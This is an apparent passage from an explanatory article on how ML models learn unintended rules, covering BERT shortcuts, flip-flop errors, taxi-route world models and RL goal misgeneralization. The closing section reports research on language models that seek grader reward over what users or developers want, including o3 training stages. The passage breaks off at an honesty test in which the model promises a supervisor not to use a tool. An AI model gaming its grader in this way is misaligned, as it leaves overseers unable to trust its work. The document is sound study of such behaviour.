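| "Unless the senators ran, …" → "The senators ran" | no entailment | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …" → "The banker ran" | entailment | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | entailment | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows show transfer, since the model learned from other sentence types that shared words are not enough for entailment. The last three suggest that it sometimes replaced one shortcut with another. It answered "no entailment" to almost every sentence that opened with a "because" or "unless" clause, which is right for "unless" and wrong for "because". In the last row, the added examples still included passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, and McCoy and colleagues think the model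 may have learned that passives never do. Adding decisive cases for one condition can therefore create a new gap in the learned rule if those cases are one-sided.

### One hundred copies of the same model

You can't tell from a single trained BERT whether its errors come from the data or from chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples, both set by a number called the random seed.

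All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI sentences they had not trained on. Any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On HANS, they differed most on lexical-overlap examples where the correct answer was "no entailment":

| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
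| Premise with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Premise with a clause such as "who the tourists saw" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Premise with two objects joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |

These results are direct evidence of underdetermination because the same training procedure produced different rules from the same data, with nearly the same score. With only one model, one would have to argue that another rule would have fitted the training data about as well. The rules do not fit the data exactly equally, because MNLI contains those 261 exceptions, but getting all of them right instead of wrong changes accuracy by much less than the 1.2 points that separate the best and worst copies.

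None of the copies had learned the intended rule. Even the best one correctly classified only 55% of the "no entailment" examples across the five kinds of lexical overlap, and every copy failed almost completely on passive premises. Variation between seeds shows that the training data are consistent with more than one rule. But copies can also agree because they share a bias toward the same wrong answer, so researchers who train several copies and find that they agree should still run a targeted test.

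McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on MNLI has many equally good end points, and that the seed determines which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports a version of this. It reports that the copies fall into two groups, one that makes some use of sentence structure and another that treats sentences roughly as bags of words. The two groups occupy separate low-loss regions in the space of possible weights. Once a copy is in one region, small adjustments are unlikely to move it to the other.

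Attempts to correct the shortcut are also unstable. *UNMASK* (2026) retrained BERT with three seeds, and the models averaged 9.5% on lexical-overlap cases where the shortcut fails. Product of experts, a method that reduces the training signal from examples a shortcut already explains, raised the average to 54%. The standard deviation between seeds was still 19 percentage points, so a developer using this method could get a much better or worse model depending on the seed.

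### Underspecification in other models

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT. They pretrained it five times and trained each version on MNLI with 20 seeds. Ordinary accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, while results on HANS again varied widely. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy would therefore be little better than choosing at random if the goal were to do well on HANS.

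They found the same pattern in image recognition. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The lower average may only mean that the task is harder, but the spread between copies also grew more than twentyfold, which shows that ordinary training had not determined how a copy should treat such images.

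Another test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone with a named occupation or to another person. The grammar determines the right answer, but a model can also guess from the share of women in that occupation. The models' ordinary accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The correlation between how they treated an occupation and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to accuracy. Some models therefore relied on gender less than others that were about equally accurate, and ordinary accuracy could not be used to tell them apart.

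D'Amour and colleagues use a simple epidemic model to show how this can happen even when the model has exactly the right form. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the average number of days that someone stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at a rate of approximately

β − 1/D

The growth rate is 0.3 a day both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10. Early case counts cannot distinguish these two settings, even though the settings predict different peaks. In the researchers' simulation, two settings that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value for D determined which setting the fitting procedure returned. Data on how long patients remain infectious would determine which setting is correct, just as the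 HANS-like examples determined how BERT should treat many kinds of sentence.

### Logic puzzles sampled in two ways

MNLI contains few cases that show which rule a model has learned, and online workers may have introduced some of its patterns by accident. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* by generating logic puzzles from a fixed set of adjectives. For example, the premises might be that Alice is kind and generous, that anyone kind and generous is helpful, and that anyone helpful is friendly. The model must determine whether it follows that Alice is friendly.

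Forward chaining is a simple procedure that always gives the right answer. It applies every rule whose conditions are already known to be true, adds the conclusions to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The example takes two rounds. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent this procedure. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first performs one round, and this network solved every puzzle that needed at most ten rounds.

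They then tried to teach BERT the procedure from examples, which they generated in two ways. The "rules-first" method chose facts and rules at random and worked out what followed from them. The "answers-first" method chose at random which adjectives should be true, then chose facts and rules that agreed with those choices. Both methods could produce every puzzle. Each training collection was drawn from 560,000 puzzles, divided evenly by the number of steps needed, from zero to six.

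| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A model that had learned forward chaining would score the same on both samples. A model trained on a mixture of the two scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new puzzles from that mixture. But when the researchers slightly altered the answers-first method so that puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2%.

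One shortcut was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first sample, the answer was "yes" for about 50% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues built a new training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. The model trained on it scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first puzzles, up from 57.3%.

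That is an improvement, but many other features also predict the answer, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Removing them all by discarding puzzles quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some combination of features has the answer "yes", and p is above one half, balancing the answers requires generating at least

1 / (2 × (1 − p))

times as many puzzles as the final set needs. For puzzles with 15 facts, p was about 91%, which requires between five and six times as many. Fixing the average rule length and the number of rules as well raised p to 99.1% and the requirement to about 56 times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could feasibly remove every such feature.

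This case differs from the 100 copies because the intended rule would have scored noticeably better. Forward chaining solves every puzzle, while the rules-first model missed 4.5% of the six-step puzzles even on its own kind of test. The model was far from learning the rule exactly, but it made so few mistakes on the ordinary test that they looked like small flaws in a correct procedure.

### Shortcuts in newer language models

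Some current models don't have BERT's difficulty with these puzzles. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) generated similar puzzles needing up to 11 steps. They wrote one version with ordinary adjectives and another with random strings such as "a#d}", which remove any help from word meanings. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100% on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words but only 65% with random strings, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 65% on both.

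GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer, whereas BERT must answer within a fixed number of layers. Claude's drop could mean that it relied on familiar words, but strings full of punctuation may also be harder to read. Roy and colleagues varied the puzzles' depth and vocabulary rather than the sampling method, so they did not directly test GPT-5 for the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found. GPT-5's perfect score does rule out a failure on deep puzzles as severe as BERT's, at least for this sample.

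For sentence inference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The eight do not include the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers deleted every noun from the sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

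The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36 to 70% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a collection whose writers had tried to fool strong models. The difference probably comes from clues in how people write hypotheses. Words such as "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction in MNLI, and a simple classifier that never saw the premise scored 54% there, compared with 33% for guessing. The OLMo 3 model with 32 billion parameters did not depend less on such clues than the one with 7 billion, keeping 70% on MNLI compared with 68%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%), but the researchers tested it on only 400 examples from each task.

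The models might instead have remembered MNLI from their training data. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known clues. With nouns removed from the examples, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their advantage on the other examples.

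With complete sentences, however, the eight models scored 93 to 98% on the new examples that lacked the usual clues, so they can judge whether one sentence follows from another without them. This is an improvement on a model that only compares words, although the examples were fairly easy and most had been checked by a single volunteer.

The models still use the clues when other information is missing, which may be sensible when a sentence's nouns have been removed. This doesn't show that a clue would override the meaning of a complete sentence. HANS tests that more directly because its sentences are complete and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

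## Transformer errors on rare sequences and on taxi routes

When a model learns from ordinary sentences, researchers can only estimate how rare the decisive cases are. With strings of symbols that follow a simple rule, they can calculate this exactly and train different kinds of network on the same data. Only some of the networks fail when the decisive cases are rare. Experiments with taxi routes, however, show that a model can give wrong answers on rare inputs even after learning most of the rule.

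### Remembering one bit

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores a single bit, a 0 or a 1. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, turned it into a task for language models. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. The bit after "w" (write) goes into memory, the bit after "i" (ignore) is random and has no effect, and the bit after "r" (read) must match the one in memory. For example:

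w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0

The intended rule is to answer each read with the bit that followed the most recent write. The first read therefore gives 1, and the second gives 0 because a new write has replaced the 1.

Each training string had 256 instructions, beginning with a write and ending with a read. Liu and colleagues chose the instructions in between at random, with 80% ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. They built two harder tests. In the sparse test, 98% of the instructions were ignores, so the last write was often far away. In the dense test, only 10% were ignores, which put many writes close together. Every valid string can occur in all three mixes, but with very different frequencies.

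The transformers made no errors on the 26,508 reads of the ordinary test, apart from a few networks that had not finished learning. On sparse and dense strings, most of them made occasional errors that were hard to predict.

If a fraction w of the instructions are writes, the probability that the last write came more than k instructions before a read is (1 − w)^k, as long as the read comes late enough in the string.

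| Instructions since the last write | Training strings | Sparse test |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10 | 35% | 90% |
| more than 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| more than 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

Each transformer trained on 160,000 strings containing about 4.2 million reads. Only about 70 of these reads came more than 100 instructions after the last write. The ordinary test contains less than one such read on average, so a network that gets every such read wrong still has a good chance of a perfect score.

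A network may not need to look back that far, because each earlier read also displays the stored bit. The probability that 100 instructions in a row contain neither a write nor a read is about one in five billion (0.8^100) in training and 13% in the sparse test.

Dense strings, by contrast, are rare in training because they contain few ignores. In the dense test, about two-thirds of 20-instruction stretches contain at most two ignores, while in training the probability of such a stretch is about 3 in 100 billion. The last write in a dense string is usually only one or two instructions back, but other writes nearby may carry the wrong bit.

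### Attempts to remove the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a setting that would remove the errors. Their standard network had six layers and 19 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They trained 500 copies of it, and error rates on the harder tests varied widely between copies. The rates also rose and fell during a single training run, while the score on ordinary strings stayed flat.

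Training for up to ten times as long, or on up to ten times as many ordinary strings, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Network size had no clear effect. Randomly blanking half of the network's input features during training helped more, cutting errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Fixed codes for each symbol's position helped most on dense strings. No setting reliably removed the errors on both.

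The most effective remedy was to train on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings. Six of the 25 networks trained this way made no errors in testing. Each of the two harder tests has about 350,000 reads, so by the earlier bound on undetected failures, these six probably fail on fewer than one in 100,000 reads from either test's mix of strings. The other 19 still made errors, but far fewer than before.

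### A recurrent network with the same data

As a control, Liu and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network widely used before transformers. It had 133,000 parameters, less than 1% as many as the standard transformer, and was trained on a twentieth as many strings. On average, these strings contained only three or four reads that came more than 100 instructions after the last write. In all 100 runs, the LSTM made no errors on sparse or dense strings.

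Rarity alone therefore can't explain the transformers' errors. An LSTM updates its memory with the same weights after every symbol. To follow the intended rule, it has to replace the stored bit after a write and keep it otherwise. Long gaps are rare, but a gap of 100 instructions only repeats the "keep" step 100 times, and the LSTM's 8,000 training strings contained about 1.8 million such steps.

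A transformer has no such running memory. It uses attention, which gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights. The most recent write has to score higher than every other position, so the network must combine what a symbol is with how recent it is. A simplified calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose a write scores c points, an ignore scores nothing, and every position loses d points for each instruction between it and the read. A write at distance D then outscores an ignore at distance 1 only if

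D < 1 + c/d

With c = 10 and d = 0.1, the network can find a write up to about 100 instructions away, but two neighbouring writes differ by only 0.1 points. They get almost equal weight, so the network may confuse them in dense strings. Raising d to 1 separates them better but reduces the range to 11 instructions, which is bad for sparse strings. A real transformer has several layers and can learn better solutions. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to represent the rule, so the errors come from the solution that training produces.

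The researchers' plots of attention weights are consistent with this account. Networks trained to concentrate their attention sometimes put most of it on the wrong write. The transformers were usually right about distant writes and sometimes wrong about close ones, so the researchers rejected the simpler explanation that the networks use only the last few symbols. A network that did so would have to guess whenever the last write was far away.

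### Later work on flip-flop strings

Theoretical work has since supported the view that attention is poorly suited to this task. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) points out that attention ignores the order of its inputs unless position strongly affects the weights. State-space models, a newer kind of network with a running memory, can easily represent the rule for strings of any length. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), standard attention with fixed numerical precision cannot locate the most recent write. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that transformers tend to learn separate solutions for different sequence lengths, while recurrent networks share one solution across lengths.

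In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared nine versions of attention on Liu and colleagues' tests. All nine scored 100% on ordinary strings. The table shows the accuracy of five versions, averaged over four runs.

| How the network handles position | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position information | 100% | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| A learned code for each position | 100% | 90.6% | 27.4% |
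| Rotary encoding, common in language models | 100% | 72.8% | 100% |
| A learned rate of forgetting | 100% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The five versions are indistinguishable on the ordinary test, but a network without position information gets nearly every dense string wrong, and one with rotary encoding gets more than a quarter of the sparse strings wrong. Opper and colleagues attribute these errors to the conflict between content and position. Their method, TRA, first discards irrelevant positions and then counts distance only among those that remain. In the calculation above, TRA would discard the ignores before counting distance, so d could be large without shortening the network's range.

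When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, only recurrent networks and training on rare strings had worked. TRA shows that a suitable form of attention can also learn the rule from data in which the difficult cases are extremely rare. *PaTH Attention* (2025) describes another design that works, in which the effect of distance depends on the symbols in between. A one-layer network with this design made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and about one per million on sparse ones. But the three comparison networks already had error rates of 7 to 10% on ordinary strings, so in that experiment the ordinary test alone would have revealed their weakness.

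Liu and colleagues suspected that similar errors cause some of the mistakes language models make about text they have just read. They found that several models of the time lost track of whether Alice had left a light on as more sentences about Bob eating fruit came in between. But they could not trace these mistakes to attention and presented the connection as a hypothesis.

### Routes through Manhattan

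In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a more complicated rule, the street map of Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The transformers never saw the map, but a model that had learned it could predict which turns are possible at any intersection.

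The researchers took the start and end points from real taxi rides and created three training sets: one of shortest routes, one of routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one of random walks. To test how well the models handled unexpected turns, the researchers replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones. The last four columns show how many of the resulting routes were valid.

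| Training routes | Next turn legal | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | almost 100% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first model found the shortest route in 97% of cases, but almost a third of its routes became invalid when the researchers forced detours on 1% of turns. Its training data contained only shortest routes, so it had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The model trained on random walks, which include many odd turns, performed much better with detours. It did worse when each detour was the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. With such detours on 75% of turns, only 51% of its routes were valid.

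Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which predicts the legal next moves perfectly in every situation must have recovered the whole rule, but that nearly perfect predictions do not imply a nearly correct rule. They illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so a move is illegal only if its column is full. When each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

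The researchers therefore designed tests that cover longer continuations. One of these, sequence compression, uses two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the other two models scored 0.10 or less.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their method added a false street only when real streets could not explain a route. The resulting map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. To test whether random errors could produce such a map, they added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far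 from having recovered the street map.

Part of the problem was too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks six times instead of once. With 75% random detours, it produced valid routes 85% of the time, compared with 74% in the original study, and its compression score was 0.65. They then added a second training goal, predicting the network's own next internal state from its current state and the next turn. This gives a transformer some of the step-by-step character of a recurrent network. It raised the share of valid routes with detours to 95% and the compression score to 0.71, and the reconstructed map had fewer false streets.

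### Which rule a model falls back on

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested trained models on new tasks. They trained a model further, separately on each of many small datasets whose answers depended only on the true state of the world, such as the position on a board. A small dataset leaves most answers open, so the rest depend on how the model tends to generalize. A model that has learned the true states should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state.

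Researchers trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's, and three did not depend on distance.

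This comparison may be somewhat unfair. The researchers also trained a simpler model that recovered Newton's law, but they gave it the masses directly. The transformer had to work from the positions, and a light planet's path around a heavy sun depends very little on the planet's mass. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can predict orbits accurately without favouring Newton's law when it learns something new.

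A simpler experiment avoids this difficulty. An object moves left or right along a line with five positions, and the model sees only the moves. All the networks predicted legal moves 100% of the time. After further training on small datasets, the LSTM gave matching answers for 78% of sequences that ended at the same position, compared with 48% for the transformer. As with flip-flop strings, two kinds of network had the same ordinary score but had learned differently.

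The study also suggests that the models track which next moves are legal instead of the true state. The researchers took networks that could play the board game Othello and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. Networks also tended to treat different states alike if the same moves were legal in both. Training that rewards only legal moves does little to make a network separate such states, except where the difference matters later in the game.

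### A faithful map inside the network

These studies drew conclusions about the learned rule from the models' answers. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the large model that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks, and reached a different conclusion about it in *World Modeling in Transformers*.

They first found a characteristic pattern for each intersection by averaging the network's internal activity over many visits and comparing this with its overall average. Using these patterns, they could tell where the taxi was on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had also read the taxi's position from the network, but information can be present in a network without affecting its answers.

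Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information by changing it. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. When the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the pattern of the second. In 93% of 200 cases, the model made the move that was correct for the second intersection. It never did so without the change, and adding the pattern of a random intersection had this effect only 8% of the time.

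The network also represents the streets. The researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection, specified a turn, and observed which other pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, that pattern represented the correct next intersection. A separate component, which they call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

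The model's errors came mainly from losing track of its position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as patterns in 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among these patterns lies in only 244 dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. That turn is often legal at the true position too, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. Vafa and colleagues had found such grouping by legal moves in Othello, but here the network could also distinguish individual intersections.

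The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of the training distribution, but 5.4% of the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. Forced detours also lead to these positions, because the turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability usually leads away from the destination.

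Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal by adding the correct intersection's pattern after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains show that the model could use its map better when the position signal was clear, but the method is not a practical repair because someone has to supply the taxi's correct position.

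Their results also show that a model can get a low compression score because the rest of the ride is difficult, even when it has correctly identified the intersection where that part begins. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Vafa and colleagues had also used this test on language models, and reported that GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on compression. That score is now weaker evidence that GPT-4 did not understand the puzzles.

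### A missing rule or a rule badly applied

In their reply, Beckmann and colleagues also used the same methods on the taxi models trained on shortest routes, but found no faithful map in those.

| Measure | Shortest | Shortest, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections recognised with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections whose pattern redirects the taxi in most trials | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
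| Streets recovered from internal activity | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Success with 75% forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The last two models in the table have the same size and design, so the difference between them comes from their training routes. Both models trained on shortest routes had learned a goal compass but only fragments of the map, which was enough for ordinary routes but useless after a few detours. Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion holds for these models. They were also right that the random-walk model is unreliable and that next-turn accuracy hides this, but they went too far in inferring from its routes that its map was incoherent. Their control with random errors ruled out errors that are equally likely everywhere, but not errors that concentrate on long, difficult rides and send the taxi to particular wrong places.

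Beckmann and colleagues have not shown that the random-walk model learned the rule exactly. About a quarter of the streets failed the test in which the researchers inserted an intersection, and 28% of rides with forced detours still failed after the researchers had reinforced the position. The model has learned most of the rule if judged by its internal computation, although its outputs alone would suggest that it has not learned the rule.

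An ordinary targeted test can't distinguish these two kinds of failure, because it records only wrong answers. Telling them apart takes three more checks: whether the relevant information is present in the network, whether changing it changes the answers as the rule predicts, and whether restoring it corrects the errors. The flip-flop transformers have been only partly checked in this way. Liu and colleagues saw some of them attend to the wrong write, which suggests a badly applied rule, but they warn that attention weights can be misleading and did not test the effect of changing them. BERT's mistakes on HANS could also be failures to use what it had learned, since earlier work had found that it could tell subjects from objects.

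The models therefore need different repairs. Those trained on shortest routes need data that covers the missing streets and shows how to recover from a wrong turn. The random-walk model already has the streets but needs to track its position better on long rides. Two smaller models trained on random walks had maps of similar quality but lost track of their position a third and a sixth as often as it did, and they completed 77.5% and 78.5% of rides with forced detours. Beckmann and colleagues expect that it would help to train on more rides in which the taxi is still far from its destination after many moves, but they did not test this.

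## Agents whose learned goal matches the intended one only in training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely, without showing the agent the correct action.

Two goals that earn the same reward throughout training are indistinguishable to this procedure, like two rules that fit the same log. But learning the wrong goal can have different consequences from learning the wrong rule. The taxi models made illegal turns when they lost their way, whereas an agent with the wrong goal may pursue it very competently.

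### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. A program generates as many levels as the researchers need. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn a reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level.

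The levels vary so much that an agent has to learn to run, jump and dodge instead of memorising a sequence of moves. But the coin is always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and getting to that end earn exactly the same reward. A test on new levels from the same program can't distinguish the two goals either.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization to distinguish it from failures in which an agent no longer does anything sensible.

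*CoinRun* (2023), a replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then tested it on levels where the coin's position was random. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A character running to the end of a level will often touch the coin on the way, and a baseline agent used to estimate how often this happens got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The difference could simply mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, and when it missed a coin it carried on to the right. A targeted test like this one therefore needs a baseline for how often an agent that ignores the coin would collect it anyway.

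### How many levels had to change

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in varying shares of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and randomizing it in more levels increased this further.

In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000 levels. Not all of these are decisive cases, because an agent that runs to the end picks up some of the coins anyway. Based on the replication's baseline, it would miss the coin in at most about 900 of them, or 0.9% of the training set. That share is small, but it is about 20 times the share of Bench-Capon's claimants who failed only the distance condition.

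Agents can learn to find the coin without seeing it in every part of a level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another CoinRun experiment in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The trained agents found coins anywhere in a level, including the middle and the left.

A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, probably because going to the corner still brought it close to the cheese and so hurt its performance only a little. The coin and cheese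 experiments differ in other ways too, so they don't establish a general rule for how much variation is enough.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the wrong goal matched the intended one perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues designed another game in which the wrong goal was only a good approximation of the intended one. An agent in a maze collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but it earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

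The researchers then reversed the proportions, so that half of the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it left the remaining chests unopened and tried to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn as a goal because it is a necessary step towards the reward and happens more often than opening chests.

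How a developer should fix an agent depends on whether it is incompetent or has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of possible actions and scores them. Better predictions make such an agent more capable, but if the scoring is wrong, they also make it better at reaching the wrong results. Strengthening the taxi model's sense of position improved its routes because it was already heading for the right destination. A similar repair would only help the CoinRun agent reach the end of the level more reliably.

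These were small networks playing simple games, and the researchers had arranged the training levels so that the two goals coincided. The experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it happens when nobody deliberately makes the goals coincide.

### Separating the grader from the user

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming. An automatic grader scores each answer, for example by running tests on the code. The goals "get a high score from the grader" and "do what the users or developers want" lead to the same answer whenever the grader rewards the answer those people want.

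In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell these apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Models sometimes mention the grader in their written reasoning, but they can also act on such beliefs without mentioning them, so the researchers changed the beliefs and tested whether the behavior changed.

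To teach the models the grader's preferences, the researchers trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and discussions. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Python treats both the same, so neither choice is more correct. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, because the model could then have imitated those responses.

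A second copy of the model trained on documents with the two preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is then

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers single quotes)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. For most results, the researchers compared log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)) for a rate r, because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

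The documents have to give the two parties opposite preferences, because otherwise a model can infer what one party wants from what the other wants. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model that serves users could similarly do what the grader rewards because it assumes users want the same thing.

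To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method correctly identified all three on short Python tasks. On three other kinds of coding task, it still identified the grader and leadership versions, but it showed the users version leaning slightly towards the grader. The method may have measured that version correctly, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training to please users had been the least successful of the three.

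### Results from o3 and other models

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was only for capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage, they trained 36 copies on different documents. The documents covered three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law.

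On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over each of the other three parties as training went on. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, whereas they would be expected to grow too if later models had merely absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on two of the other evaluations.

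Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these two preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

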